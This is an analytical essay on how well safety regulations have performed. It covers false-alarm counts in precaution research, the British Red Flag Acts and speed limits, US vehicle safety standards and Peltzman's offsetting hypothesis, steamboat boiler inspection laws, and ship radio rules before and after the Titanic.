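Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, and say they published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise. With 88 cases, they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. Their confidence seems justified insofar as many claims of over-regulation in the literature were careless, and some concerned well-established dangers such as global warming and second-hand smoke. But this does not show that the unsettled claims were wrong too.

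One of their explanations for the scarcity of false alarms is that some companies recruit experts to deny risks and allege over-regulation, which would fill the list of alleged ones with unfounded claims. Another is that agencies rarely act on weak evidence, because court challenges, cost-benefit analysis and slow procedures hinder them. If so, the low count comes from a system that was not very precautionary, and is poor evidence of how many false alarms a system that acted sooner would produce. Yet Hansen and colleagues had concluded that worries about false alarms were not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future.

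Greiner shows why the distinction is important by treating regulation like a medical test. Let P be the share of suspected dangers that are real. Let Se be the sensitivity of the assessment, meaning the share of real dangers it detects, and Sp its specificity, meaning the share of harmless activities it clears. If regulators act whenever the assessment is positive, the share of their actions that are false alarms is

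(1 − Sp)(1 − P) / [Se × P + (1 − Sp)(1 − P)].

In Greiner's example, the assessment detects 99 per cent of real dangers and clears 80 per cent of harmless activities. If 80 per cent of the suspected dangers are real, about 5 per cent of the rules will be false alarms. That share rises to 17 per cent if half are real, and to 45 per cent if only a fifth are. The accuracy figures are illustrative, since nobody knows them for real agencies. But because false alarms become more common as fewer suspected dangers are real, a government that extends precaution to more speculative dangers should expect a higher share of them than in the past, even if its scientists are as good as before. Extending precaution can still be the right policy if the harms it prevents are large enough.

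### The ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's two volumes contain 34 case studies. According to the Agency's *More or less precaution?*, five describe precautionary action: the European ban on growth hormones for cattle, European rules on genetically modified organisms, French bans on a toxic boat paint and on a pesticide, and a late European ban on some antibiotics in animal feed. Most of the others are about late rules and missed hazards.

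A warning about a harmless product would never have prompted a chapter, so five in 34 is not the rate at which governments heed warnings. The editors of the 2001 volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did and when, what the resulting costs and benefits were, and what others could learn. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports a gap between warning and action of many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. The authors struggled to answer the question about costs and benefits, and the editors did not attempt a total.

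The histories do establish how delay happens after a warning. British officials identified mad cow disease in cattle in 1986 and cited the lack of evidence that cows passed it to their calves, but nobody began the research to check until 1989. That research eventually showed that cows did pass it on. In 1969 a British committee under Michael Swann warned that antibiotics in farming could produce resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow up many of its concerns until the 1990s. In both cases a fairly cheap study could have tested an assumption years earlier.

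The European Environment Agency describes three chemicals on which regulators acted promptly once there was evidence in people: the drug diethylstilboestrol, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide dibromochloropropane. Between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of reduced sperm production, were enough to prompt action. These rules were still late, because people had already been harmed. But the harm was distinctive enough for doctors or the victims themselves to recognise, unlike a common illness with several possible causes.

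Hansen and Tickner set a demanding standard for false alarms, while the editors looked for examples of ignored warnings. The ratio of four false alarms to 29 other histories therefore mainly reflects how they selected the cases, and is not enough on its own to compare the two kinds of error.

### A random sample of risks

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* avoids much of this problem by selecting risks at random. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues started with 11,992 entries from 403 published lists of risks. After merging duplicates and dropping entries that were too vague or concerned other regions, they had 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random, and two researchers independently scored each one for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if they were equally strict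 or the researchers could not tell.

Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout for 33 of the 100 risks, including 12 for which the researchers found no regulation. Europe was stricter throughout for 11 and the United States for 9. Europe became relatively stricter over time for 21 risks and the United States for 14. The pattern was more complicated for the remaining 12.

The sample also gives a rare measurement of selection bias. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel used prominent cases to argue that the United States was more precautionary than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe then overtook it. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only five of the 100 randomly sampled risks showed this reversal. Among the 80 or so risks caused by business, which were closer to Vogel's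 subject, the share was still only 6 per cent. Vogel replied that a sample weighted by importance might look different. Wiener and colleagues think this implausible, and note that the United States had become stricter than Europe on tobacco and fine-particle pollution, two of the largest killers. However, the scores give every risk equal weight, regardless of how many people it kills.

The scores are only relative, though. Suppose both governments ban a harmless dye and both ignore a lethal dust. Each risk scores 0 every year, as it would if both had regulated it perfectly. If one government then bans the dust, it becomes the more precautionary side and gains a point, the same as it would for banning a second harmless dye. The researchers did not measure how large each risk was, whether people obeyed the rules or whether the rules worked. They also did not record when evidence of danger first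 appeared, so the scores cannot show whether a rule that came before the other side's was early given the evidence.

### What a proper count would need

A proper base-rate study would apply the same random sampling to a different list, consisting of every safety rule that a set of agencies issued over some period, including the obscure ones. To find missed hazards, it would also sample warnings that reached those agencies but led to no rule. For each case, researchers would record what officials expected at the time before looking up what happened, then judge both whether the danger was real and how strict the rule was. They would need to report unsettled cases separately and give costs and harms alongside the counts, since one missed hazard as harmful as asbestos can outweigh a great many needless labels.

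Such a study would take a lot of work. If a quarter of rules were premature, researchers would need to judge about 290 to estimate that share to within five percentage points. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants spent about a year compiling and sorting the list. Two full-time researchers spent another year categorising the risks and scoring 100 of them. Neither stage involved judging whether the rules were correct. In 2013 Wiener and colleagues were planning to study a representative sample of 30 risks more closely. Thirty cases are few enough to examine each one properly, but if the share were one quarter, the margin of error would be about fifteen percentage points either way.

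## Road vehicles, from the Red Flag Act to vehicle safety standards

No one has made a proper count of how safety rules turned out, so case histories are the most detailed evidence. Road vehicles are a good first case because some of their rules were premature and others were too weak. Britain held its first motor cars to rules that Parliament had written for heavy steam engines. In 1930, when more than 7,000 people died on its roads, it passed an Act removing the speed limit for cars. The United States set no national standards for car design until after 1966, more than sixty years after cars began killing Americans.

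| British Act | Speed limit | Person walking ahead | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph, 5 in towns | None | All road locomotives |
| 1865 | 4 mph, 2 in towns | 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | All road locomotives |
| 1878 | Unchanged | 20 yards ahead, no flag | All road locomotives |
| 1896 | 14 mph or less | None | Vehicles under three tons |
| 1903 | 20 mph | None | Motor cars |
| 1930 | None | None | Private cars |
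| 1934 | 30 mph in built-up areas | None | Cars |

### Rules for traction engines

In 1861 almost every self-propelled vehicle on British roads was a traction engine, a heavy steam engine on wheels that hauled loads or worked ploughs and threshing machines. Some weighed more than ten tons and nearly filled a country lane. The *Locomotive Act 1861* limited their speed and let a Secretary of State prohibit any engine that wore out the roads or was "dangerous or inconvenient to the public".

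Because the Home Secretary could restrict traction engines by order, supporters of the Red Flag Act could present it as a relief. The Earl of Hardwicke told the House of Lords in 1865 that people had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that the use of the engines had almost stopped, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, disputed this. He said he had never banned the engines anywhere, but confirmed that several of his orders confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven (Hansard, 26 April 1865). Lord Kinnaird, whose farms lay five miles apart, said he would have to give up his two machines under such an order.

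The 1865 Act took away the Home Secretary's power and allowed larger engines, up to 9 feet wide and 14 tons. In exchange, it cut the speed limits by more than half and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk ahead. Farmers could now move their engines by day, but only at walking pace.

Neither side offered much evidence about the danger. Grey mentioned fatal accidents without saying how many. Another member replied that engines had run through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without a fatal accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and claimed not to have frightened a single horse. None of them compared the number of accidents with the number of engines.

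Damage to the roads was easier to demonstrate. In 1878 one member reported that the yearly cost of maintaining a road near Oswestry had risen from £26 to £500 a mile since the engines arrived, while the engines' owners had stopped paying tolls. Rules on weight and wheels therefore addressed a real harm, whether or not the requirement for a man to walk in front was justified.

### When the flag ceased to be required

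The flag seems to have been a late addition. The Commons voted 90 to 32 that the attendant should walk no more than sixty yards ahead of the vehicle. Lord Carnarvon then objected in the Lords that the attendant might stay only five or ten yards ahead, too close to prevent an accident, and described someone signalling by hand. The final Act required the attendant to walk at least sixty yards ahead and added a red flag "constantly displayed".

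Within eight years Parliament had evidence that the flag was counterproductive. Colonel Chaplin called it useless and cited witnesses who had told an 1873 committee that it frightened horses (Hansard, 20 June 1877). This countervailing risk was unusually direct, because the flag was supposed to protect people with horses. Another member believed that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting the engines, but the government came to agree with the witnesses. The minister in charge, George Sclater-Booth, said that everyone agreed on getting rid of the flag because it "did more harm than good" (Hansard, 9 July 1878).

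At that stage the bill required the attendant to walk beside the engine. Beresford Hope objected that in a crooked lane the attendant would then reach a frightened horse too late. The Commons kept the clause by 185 votes to 76, but the final Act required the attendant to go at least twenty yards ahead to help horses and carriages past. The Act also replaced the paragraph that had required the flag with one that does not mention it, so the legal duty to carry a flag ended in England in 1878. The duty probably ended in Scotland at about the same time, because a speaker in Hansard for 1 August 1878 said the separate Scottish bill followed the English clauses.

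Popular accounts often date the end of the red flag requirement too late. The Solicitors Journal credits the 1896 Act with abolishing the flag carrier. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015) includes a photograph of Charles Rolls's first car behind a man with a red flag, with a caption that describes the flag as a legal requirement of the time. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says the 1878 Act left the matter to local authorities. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* gives the correct date.

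The belief that the law still required a red flag in 1896 was already causing confusion that year. Henry Chaplin, the minister who introduced the bill to free light vehicles from the old restrictions, wrongly told the Commons on 30 June that someone still had to wave one (Hansard, 1896). Some counties had passed byelaws requiring a flag, although they had no power to do so, and this may have added to the confusion. When a constable in Kent stopped William Arnold's imported Benz in January 1896, he complained, correctly, that nobody was walking in front, and he did not mention a flag.

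The red flag requirement, the most ridiculed part of the Red Flag Act, lasted thirteen years and ended before Carl Benz patented a car in 1886. Early motorists still had to comply with the rules requiring a walking attendant and a crew of three, and with the 4 mph limit.

### Whether the Acts cost Britain its lead

Those rules applied to motor cars because the 1865 Act covered any locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power" (quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*). In 1895 John Henry Knight built a petrol car with little more than one horsepower and a weight of less than 5 hundredweight (about 250 kilograms). It was legally a locomotive, like a 14-ton traction engine, and magistrates fined Knight for using it without a licence.

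Politicians at the time thought the law had done economic damage. Chaplin told the Commons in 1896 that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the main patents. The former minister A. J. Mundella said that Britain had too often handicapped itself by legislation. He blamed this for its backwardness in telephones and in electricity, where Parliament had passed a restrictive Electric Lighting Act in 1882.

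The dates limit how much the Acts can explain, and Britain had no lead in motor cars to lose. There were very few light vehicles anywhere before the late 1880s, though there seems to be no reliable count. The steam coaches of the 1830s had long disappeared from British roads by 1861, and only a few people were building private steam carriages. French firms began to sell petrol cars in small numbers in the early 1890s. The Acts therefore restricted petrol cars for ten years at most, and there was little trade to join until about the last five.

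The Acts may well have discouraged some experiments with light vehicles, since an inventor had little reason to develop a fast steam carriage that had to follow a pedestrian. In the 1877 debate, one member hoped to see light passenger engines running at nine or ten miles an hour. But the Acts may not be the only reason such vehicles were rare. France had no large trade in light steam carriages in the 1870s either, even though Amédée Bollée was building them there from 1873. The same member also described an obstacle older than the Acts. When a steam carriage began carrying passengers near Glasgow in about 1834, the trustees of the road raised the tolls and then covered the surface with broken stone. The stone shattered the carriage's wheels daily until a boiler burst and killed the passengers.

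The Acts also did not stop the industry they targeted. In 1877, manufacturers of traction engines unanimously reported that use of their machines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before.

The 1865 debates give little support to the many accounts that blame the railways and the horse trade for the Acts. Members argued about farmers, horses, narrow lanes and the cost of roads, and nobody put the railway companies' case, though the companies could have lobbied in private. Horse interests are easier to find in 1896, when one Irish member feared for horse breeding and another passed on a London cab driver's plea to vote against "those blessed autos". The bill passed despite this opposition, and by then the car's promoters were lobbying too. The company promoter Harry Lawson had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents, and Sir David Salomons, who had organised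 a motor exhibition, was advising officials on the new law.

Economic historians have given other reasons for Britain's slow start. S. B. Saul, writing in the 1960s, stressed that British engineers built many models in small numbers and were slow to adopt standard parts and specialised machine tools. Lawson's overpriced share issues also absorbed money and put investors off. By 1913 British factories were making roughly 34,000 vehicles a year, against 45,000 in France and 485,000 in the United States. A late start could explain part of the gap with France, but American makers had also hardly begun to sell cars by 1896, so it cannot explain most of the gap with the United States.

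The low speed limits and the required attendant may have been about right for traction engines or somewhat too strict, but the accident record is too poor to decide. The same rules were premature for light cars because they were much stricter than the danger required. Britain probably lost a few years of experience with cars as a result. Parliament could have avoided most of that loss by exempting light vehicles as soon as they appeared. It had agreed a clause on how long the 1878 rules for locomotives should last, but they stayed in force for eighteen years. A bill to exempt light vehicles came before Parliament in 1895 but lapsed when the government fell.

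### From 20 mph to no limit

The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed vehicles under three tons from the older Acts if they gave off no visible smoke or vapour. The weight limit was a guess. The original bill set it at two tons, and the speaker who explained it in Hansard for 23 April 1896 admitted to "legislating somewhat in the dark" because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. The Lords raised the limit to four tons before Parliament settled on three. Heavier engines remained under the old speed limits, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* was still reminding their owners to obey them.

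In 1903 Parliament raised the speed limit for cars to 20 mph. As cars improved, drivers ignored it. The police set speed traps, and motorists founded the Automobile Association, whose patrols warned members about the traps. *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, calls the 20 mph limit one of the least respected laws in the country's history. It was too strict for empty main roads, and so few drivers obeyed it that it was also too weak for crowded streets.

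Herbert Morrison, the transport minister, concluded that Parliament should not set a speed limit. He argued that drivers would take a limit of 30 or 40 mph to mean that such speeds were normally reasonable, when even 5 mph could be dangerous on the wrong side of a corner. The Road Traffic Act 1930 removed the limit for private cars and relied on prosecuting dangerous driving instead. It kept limits for some other vehicles, including 30 mph for those with more than seven passengers.

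Official figures for Great Britain give the following deaths.

| Year | Road deaths | Change | Speed limit for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7,305 | | 20 mph |
| 1931 | 6,691 | −8% | None |
| 1932 | 6,667 | −0.4% | None |
| 1933 | 7,202 | +8% | None |
| 1934 | 7,343 | +2% | None |
| 1935 | 6,502 | −11% | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |

Hansard for 9 April 1934 records Sir William Brass, a member of Parliament who opposed speed limits, asking whether the fall in road deaths in 1931 made a new limit useless. The minister replying, Cuthbert Headlam, said that nobody could form an estimate from these figures, and he was right. The number of vehicles had also fallen, from 2,287,326 to 2,213,722, so deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell by only 5 per cent, from 31.9 to 30.2. And 1930 had been an exceptionally bad year, with 9 per cent more deaths than 1929. That puts the 1929 total at about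 6,700, almost the same as in 1931, so deaths may just have returned to their earlier level. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall, since the 1930 Act made insurance against injuring other people compulsory and led to the first Highway Code, and the economic depression probably reduced traffic.

The later rise in deaths is just as hard to interpret. Deaths in 1934, the last full year without a limit, were only 38 higher than in 1930, the last full year with one. This is no evidence that abolition killed many people. But most drivers had ignored the old limit, so removing it may have changed their speed very little, and the small rise is therefore only weak evidence that abolition was harmless.

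Parliament nevertheless decided to try a speed limit again. Oxford had begun an experimental 30 mph limit in November 1933, and within five months the police had prosecuted 164 people for speeding, only two of them for reckless driving as well. Brass inferred that the other 162 had not been dangerous, but the purpose of a limit is to give a careful driver time to stop when somebody else makes a mistake. Oliver Stanley, by then transport minister, gave the example of a child who runs into the road. He argued that a driver has a chance of saving the child at 20 or 30 mph but not at 50 or 60.

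The Road Traffic Act 1934 set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, which it defined by their street lighting, and introduced a compulsory driving test. Road deaths fell by 841 in 1935. The test cannot have contributed much, because it became compulsory only in June and applied only to people who had started driving since April 1934. The limit is a more plausible cause, but local authorities were installing marked pedestrian crossings at the same time. Comparing streets that had the new limit with open roads that did not would provide better evidence than national totals, because deaths should have fallen mainly on the streets if the limit was responsible.

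Whatever its exact effect, the 30 mph limit came late, after tens of thousands of people had already died. The danger was also far more controllable than Parliament assumed in 1930. In 2023 Britain had about 41 million vehicles and 1,624 road deaths, or 0.4 per 10,000 vehicles, roughly one-eightieth of the 1930 rate. Better rules, roads, cars and medical care all contributed to that fall.

### American standards for the car itself

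American governments had long regulated drivers and roads but left the design of cars almost entirely to manufacturers. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, he said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. About 51,000 died in 1966.

Credible warnings had come much earlier. In a 1942 paper, the crash researcher Hugh DeHaven described people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet because whatever they landed on gave way and spread the force. He concluded that designers could make vehicles protect people in the same way. Researchers at Cornell University spent the 1950s recording which parts of a car's interior injured its occupants. Most of the first federal standards took effect in January 1968. They required seat belts, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, and brakes with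 a back-up circuit. These rules were about 25 years late, counting from DeHaven's paper.

Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, as roads improved and drivers gained experience. A simple comparison of death rates before and after 1966 would therefore overstate the effect of the standards.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency responsible for the standards, uses a different method. Its statistician Charles Kahane compared the risk of death in similar crashes with and without each safety device, then calculated how many more people would have died if no vehicle had carried the device. For example, if seat belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent and 10,000 people died while wearing them, about 18,200 would have died in the same crashes without belts (10,000 divided by 0.55). The belts therefore saved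 about 8,200 lives. Kahane added up such calculations and estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

The federal standards did not save all of those lives. Manufacturers fitted some devices before the standards required them, and many people wore seat belts only after their state required it. The method also assumes that the devices did not change how people drove.

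The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975. He reasoned that if a safer car makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, some drivers will go faster or pay less attention. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it forward to 1972. The actual death rate was about what the model predicted without regulation. Trends over time suggested that fewer car occupants had died but more pedestrians had, which would be expected if drivers were taking more risks. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset virtually all of the safety gain.

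Drivers would have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel the whole benefit of the standards. If the standards cut an occupant's risk of death in a crash by a fifth, drivers would need to have 25 per cent more crashes of the same severity. They would also have to notice the protection. Drivers can feel better brakes, but few think about how their steering column will collapse in a crash.

Critics also found problems with the projection. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected in 1977 that Peltzman had mixed deaths involving regulated cars with deaths involving motorcycles and other vehicles the standards did not cover. Motorcycling was growing quickly in those years. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that the result depended on the mathematical form of the model, and that reasonable alternatives implied regulation had saved lives. Graham and Robert Crandall found in the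 same year that drivers offset some of the benefit, but much less than all of it.

American states made wearing seat belts compulsory at different times, which gave later researchers a better comparison. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that greater use of belts had reduced deaths among car occupants, with no significant increase among pedestrians and cyclists. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had claimed. The federal total may therefore be too high, but Peltzman's finding that the benefit was completely offset looks wrong. Even if the true figure is only half of Kahane's estimate, these devices saved about 300,000 people. Many who died in the 1950s and 1960s would also have lived if Congress had acted on the early crash research.

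## Steamboats and radio, where rules followed disasters

Congress first required federal inspection of steamboats in 1838, more than a century before the first federal standards for cars. Boilers kept exploding, and Congress rewrote the law in 1852 and again in 1871, each time after more deaths. It also had to fix its first radio laws, though sooner after passing them. Most of these rules were already in force when the harm happened, so they help explain how a safety rule can fail.

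### The inspectors of 1838

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers mostly used high-pressure boilers. Until about 1850, the pumps that fed water to the boilers usually ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when a boat docked, while its fires kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. This is why explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboat safety (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous, but not why.

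In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis. The federal government then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, where a team under Alexander Dallas Bache blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive gas, and found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. France had regulated boilers since 1823. In 1836 Bache offered Congress a draft law that would have required approved metals, a minimum plate thickness and tests at three times the normal working pressure.

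Congress acted only after several more explosions. The worst, on the Moselle near Cincinnati, killed about 150 people in April 1838. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The Act left out virtually all of Bache's technical proposals, as Mashaw (2008) recounts in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a history of federal administration in this period. It required inspectors to certify that boilers were "sound and fit for use", but did not define these terms or require any test.

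A federal district judge appointed the inspectors when a boat's owner applied, and the owner paid $5 for each inspection. In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, collected complaints about this arrangement. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the candidates. Inspectors competed for fees, and a captain could choose the most lenient one along the route.

The Act also relied on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but juries would not convict for simple negligence. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years and won nine convictions. Six of the nine people convicted had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled.

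Two of the Act's few specific requirements created new risks. It required iron rods or chains instead of steering ropes, which could burn through, but these made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. It also required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which Burke's informants thought could sometimes set off an explosion.

### Pressure tests and salaried inspectors

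Encyclopedia.com's article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. That total looks too high, since Langlois and colleagues' estimates imply 238 such deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. At the end of July, a fire on the Henry Clay killed at least 70 more people on the Hudson, and Congress passed the new Act a month later. Congress then amended the law further, and in 1871 replaced almost all of it with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*.

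| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act | 1871 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' pay | Fees from owners | Federal salary | Federal salary |
| Boiler standard | "Sound and fit for use" | Yearly pressure test and a maximum working pressure | The same, plus sealed gauges that recorded excess pressure |
| Engineers | Chosen by the owner | Licensed by inspectors | Licensed, as were masters and chief mates |
| Inspectors' supervisors | None | Nine regional supervisors | Regional supervisors under a national head |
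| People protected | Mainly passengers | Mainly passengers | Passengers and crew |

The 1852 Act repaired the two main defects of the 1838 Act, its lack of a standard and its dependence on inspectors paid by the owners. In the new test, inspectors filled a boiler with cold water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The U.S. Congress limited new high-pressure boilers of standard size to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. It also required a reliable water supply whether or not the boat was moving, which dealt with the danger at the docks. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs ordered in another, so captains could no longer avoid repairs by going to a different district.

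### Deaths before and after

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers, and the number of explosions and deaths per million person-miles (a person-mile is one person travelling one mile). The following comparison combines their yearly figures and covers only boiler explosions, not fires, collisions or sinkings.

| Years | Law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
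|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | No federal law until October 1838 | 21 | 246 | 92 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 Act | 9 | 92 | 111 |
| 1853–60 | 1852 Act | 2 | 28 | 72 |

The death rate in the table fell by more than 60 per cent after the 1838 Act, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the Act once they allowed for the long-term trend. Explosions per mile had already fallen by more than 40 per cent between 1825–29 and 1831–38, without any federal law, as builders and crews gained experience. The death rate also rose while the Act was in force, from 77 per billion person-miles in 1839–45 to 101 in 1846–52.

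But the explosion rate fell by more than half in 1839, the Act's first full year, and never returned to its earlier level. The study does not give its estimate for the 1838 Act, so it is hard to tell how firmly the data rule out a small benefit. Perhaps the Moselle disaster and the threat of prosecution made some crews more careful for a while.

The evidence for the 1852 Act is better. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and estimated about 131 explosions for 1853–60, but only 47 occurred. They also tested for abrupt safety improvements in other years. They found no significant break in 1848 or 1850, and weaker ones in 1854 and 1856, which supports the view that the Act was responsible. Official figures for the western rivers also show a fall, from 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after it. The earlier number came from newspapers,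 which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If it is halved to allow for this, deaths still fell by about 60 per cent.

Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway. Owners were already fitting separate steam pumps to keep the boilers full at the dock, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of Burke's report, which explained the Franklin Institute's findings. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice in 1860. The Act may therefore have brought forward improvements that would have arrived within another decade or so.

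Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure test, while Mashaw gives it to the permanent inspectors. Congress introduced both at once, so the data can't separate their effects. But even a good test would probably have achieved little if captains could still have hired the most lenient inspector.

About 1,560 people died in steamboat explosions on the western rivers in 1839–52. Roughly 1,000 of them would have lived if the 1852 rules had been in force and had prevented the same share of explosions as they later did. Steamboat owners argued in 1840 that regulation was unfair because their boats were becoming safer and sailing ships lost far more lives. They had a point about relative danger, since the rate of deaths from explosions in 1839–52 was close to the American car death rate in the mid-1940s, although the car figures count vehicle-miles, not person-miles. But regulation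 could still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk faster.

The 1838 Act was late and too weak. This verdict holds even if the Act did some good, because Congress had a much better draft in front of it. The 1852 Act was also late, coming sixteen years after Bache's proposals. Its boiler requirements were about right (moderate confidence), since they removed much of the danger and western boat owners had wanted a better inspection system.

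### A central inspection service

The nine supervisors of 1852 had no superior to make them apply the law uniformly. As early as 1855, a Treasury agent complained that a body without a head was a monster, and "so likewise is a body with nine heads" (quoted in Short, *Steamboat-Inspection Service*, 1922).

Ten years later the boilers of the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat's certificate allowed 376 passengers, but army officers had put more than 2,000 people on board, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. A mechanic had hurriedly patched a leaking boiler a few days earlier. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,200 to 1,800. The 1852 Act prohibited carrying more passengers than the certificate allowed, but the penalty was only the fare plus $10 for each extra passenger, and it applied only if somebody sued.

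The 1871 Act provided for a Supervising Inspector-General and gave the supervisors' joint rules the force of law once the Secretary of the Treasury approved them. It also removed unqualified inspectors and extended the system to freight boats and tugs. These changes fixed the lack of central control, but they probably would not have stopped army officers from overloading a boat at the end of a war.

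The mileage estimates stop in 1860, so the 1871 Act cannot be judged the same way as the others. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that steamboat deaths fell from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million in the thirty years after 1852. That period includes both Acts and major engineering improvements. The 1871 Act was late, since the Treasury had known about the defect for sixteen years, but how many lives it saved is unsettled.

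Central control of inspection also remained weak in practice. In June 1904 the excursion steamer General Slocum caught fire in New York with 1,358 passengers aboard, and about 1,000 people died. Inspectors had examined the vessel less than six weeks earlier. After the report by the United States Commission of Investigation (1904), President Theodore Roosevelt removed three senior inspection officials for laxity and neglect. He also acknowledged that the Inspector-General, whose post Congress had created more than thirty years earlier, had no headquarters staff to check on local offices. The Inspector-General therefore still depended on what those offices reported.

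### One radio operator per ship

In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship off Massachusetts. The Republic's operator radioed for help, and nearly everyone on both ships survived. Congress responded with *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), usually called the Wireless Ship Act. From July 1911, an ocean-going passenger steamer with 50 or more people aboard could not leave an American port without a skilled operator and a radio that could reach at least 100 miles. The Act exempted steamers that ran only between ports less than 200 miles apart, according to the text in *Radio Laws of the U.S* (1931).

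The Act did not require anyone to listen through the night, and one operator could not have done so for a whole voyage. It also did not require backup power or a quick way to get messages from the radio room to the bridge.

On the night of 14 April 1912, the British cargo liner Californian stopped among ice in the North Atlantic. Its only radio operator, Cyril Evans, tried to warn the Titanic about the ice, but the Titanic's operator was busy sending passengers' messages and told him to keep out. Evans went to bed at about 11.30, roughly ten minutes before the Titanic struck an iceberg and some 45 minutes before it first called for help. Officers on the Californian saw rockets and told their captain, but nobody woke Evans until the morning. The Titanic sank at 2.20, and about 1,500 people died.

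A second operator on the Californian might not have saved many of them. The British inquiry of 1912 put the ship no more than eight to ten miles from the Titanic and concluded that it might have saved many lives, perhaps all. After explorers found the wreck in 1985, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch re-examined the evidence. Its 1992 report put the distance at about 17 to 20 miles and concluded that the Californian would probably have arrived after the Titanic had sunk. At 12 knots, 18 nautical miles would have taken an hour and a half, plus the time to get under way and steer through ice in the dark.

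The 1910 Act did not apply to the Californian, because the ship carried no passengers and had not come from an American port. It did apply to the Carpathia, which had left New York on 11 April with more than 700 passengers. That ship also had only one operator, Harold Cottam, who happened to be still listening as he got ready for bed. The Carpathia arrived at about four in the morning and picked up about 700 survivors. The rescue depended on a radio that Congress had required, although the ship's owners might well have fitted one anyway. It also depended on luck, because the ship had no night watch on the radio.

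The number of lifeboats also limited how many people could survive. British rules from 1894 set the number by a ship's size, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The Titanic was over 46,000 tons. Its lifeboats had places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard, and even that was more than the rules required. The rules were plainly too weak, because officials had not extended the scale as ships grew.

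### The repairs of 1912 and 1914

Congress amended the Wireless Ship Act in July 1912, within about a hundred days of the disaster, and each change fixed a specific omission. The new text, printed in the Department of Commerce's *Radio Laws and Regulations of the United States*, extended the rule to the Great Lakes and to ships licensed to carry 50 people, whether or not they had that many aboard. Ships now needed two or more skilled operators, with one on duty at all times, although a cargo ship could use a trained crew member as the second listener. They also needed four hours of auxiliary power and efficient communication with the bridge.

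A conference in London produced the first international convention on safety of life at sea in January 1914. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, a continuous radio watch on larger passenger ships, and an international ice patrol. The First World War kept the convention from coming fully into force, although several countries adopted parts of it and the patrol went ahead. No general treaty took effect until the 1930s.

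In October 1913 about ten ships answered a radio call from the burning liner Volturno in the North Atlantic and rescued some 520 of the roughly 650 people aboard. One rescue isn't enough to measure the effect of the new rules, but it is the kind of rescue they were meant to make possible. *RCA Review* (1938) notes that the amended Act governed American ships for many years.

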